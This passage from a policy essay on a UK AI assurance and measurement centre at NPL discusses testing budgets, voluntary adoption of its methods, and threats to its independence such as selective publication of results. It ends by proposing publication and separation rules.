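A year's budget of £2.6 million would pay for 20 scientists at £130,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for testing. In the earlier example, reliably detecting a gap of 1.5 points took about 7,500 questions per system. For AI agents that cost £5 per task, comparing two systems this way would cost £75,000, and 35 such comparisons would use up the year's budget. Other researchers have already limited their experiments because of cost. peralice tried only one added line, and Li and colleagues capped the number of questions they put to each model.

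The budget looks more reasonable if the Centre develops methods and leaves routine testing to others. If shared methods saved each of the UK's 84 specialist AI assurance firms about £31,000 a year, roughly the cost of a junior employee for part of the year, the total savings would cover the Centre's annual cost. That seems achievable, even without counting any benefit to customers, but only if the firms use the methods.

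The more serious problem is that AI developers don't have to use the Centre's tests, and a larger budget wouldn't change that. NPL's success with weights depends partly on the law that requires shops to use approved scales. No such law stops the seller of a medical chatbot from choosing an easier test. Developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, so the Centre's published results could easily make AI systems look better than they are.

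Much of metrology works without legal compulsion. Manufacturers pay for calibration because their customers demand it or because parts from different factories have to fit together. Large buyers of AI, such as the NHS, could make similar demands. Voluntary methods can also become compulsory later, and they have to exist before a law can sensibly require them. The EU put the law first, which led to delays over its high-risk rules. A few years of voluntary use is therefore a sensible start, but the Centre will probably have little effect on the worst products unless regulators or large buyers eventually insist on its methods.

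### Independent of whom?

The Centre's aims give it reasons to be lenient with the tools it examines, even if nobody tells it to be. In January 2026, NPL's chief executive said the Centre would become an "independent national resource", but the same NPL announcement said it aimed to bring trustworthy assurance tools "to market faster" and give the UK a competitive advantage. Narayan, the AI minister, added that it would help speed up AI adoption.

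Even completely honest scientists could hesitate to publish a poor test result for a product the Centre had helped to develop. Suppose the Centre had spent a year working with the start-up from earlier, whose software catches 70% of a chatbot's false statements instead of the advertised 95%. If NPL published the result, the start-up might fail, other firms might stop asking for help, and the Centre would have one fewer success to report to the government. If it didn't, hospitals might buy a tool that misses almost a third of the errors.

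Selective publication would mislead customers even if every tool were equally good and every measurement sound. Suppose 20 firms have tools that all catch 80% of false statements, and NPL tests each tool on 200 such statements. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If only the firms with above-average scores publish them, the published average will be about 82%, two points above the true rate. If some tools were worse than others, the distortion would be larger.

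Industry can also influence which questions a research body studies. Parker complains that AI companies shape much of the research on productivity and are often "mark(et)ing their own homework". Assurance firms could respond to the Centre's call for evidence, and they may well prefer research on faster AI testing to research on how often their own tests are wrong.

Parker was not writing about the Centre, and there's no evidence that it has been lenient with anyone. NPL's record is mostly reassuring. The Home Office paid for NPL's facial recognition tests, and NPL still reported the racial bias it found. A metrology institute also has a strong interest in being strict, because a reference laboratory is useless if it tells customers what they want to hear.

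The police case shows a limit to NPL's independence. NPL could measure honestly for a government client, but it did not control when anyone else learned the results. The public learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. Ministers, who want more AI adoption, might be less keen to publicise a test that found a problem in software the government had bought.

In practice, NPL can be independent of the firms it tests but not of ministers. "National resource" could mean that anyone can use the Centre's methods, or that the Centre serves national interests such as growth and security. The two aims could conflict if a British firm's product did badly in its tests.

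A few rules would help. NPL could agree with each firm before a test that it will publish the result whatever it is, perhaps after giving the firm a few months to fix any problem. It could have some staff develop a tool and others test it, using questions the developers have never seen. It could also publish a list of the firms it has helped and what they received. Some firms would refuse these terms, so the Centre would help fewer firms. But a hospital could then trust a good result from NPL, because it would know that NPL publishes bad results too.
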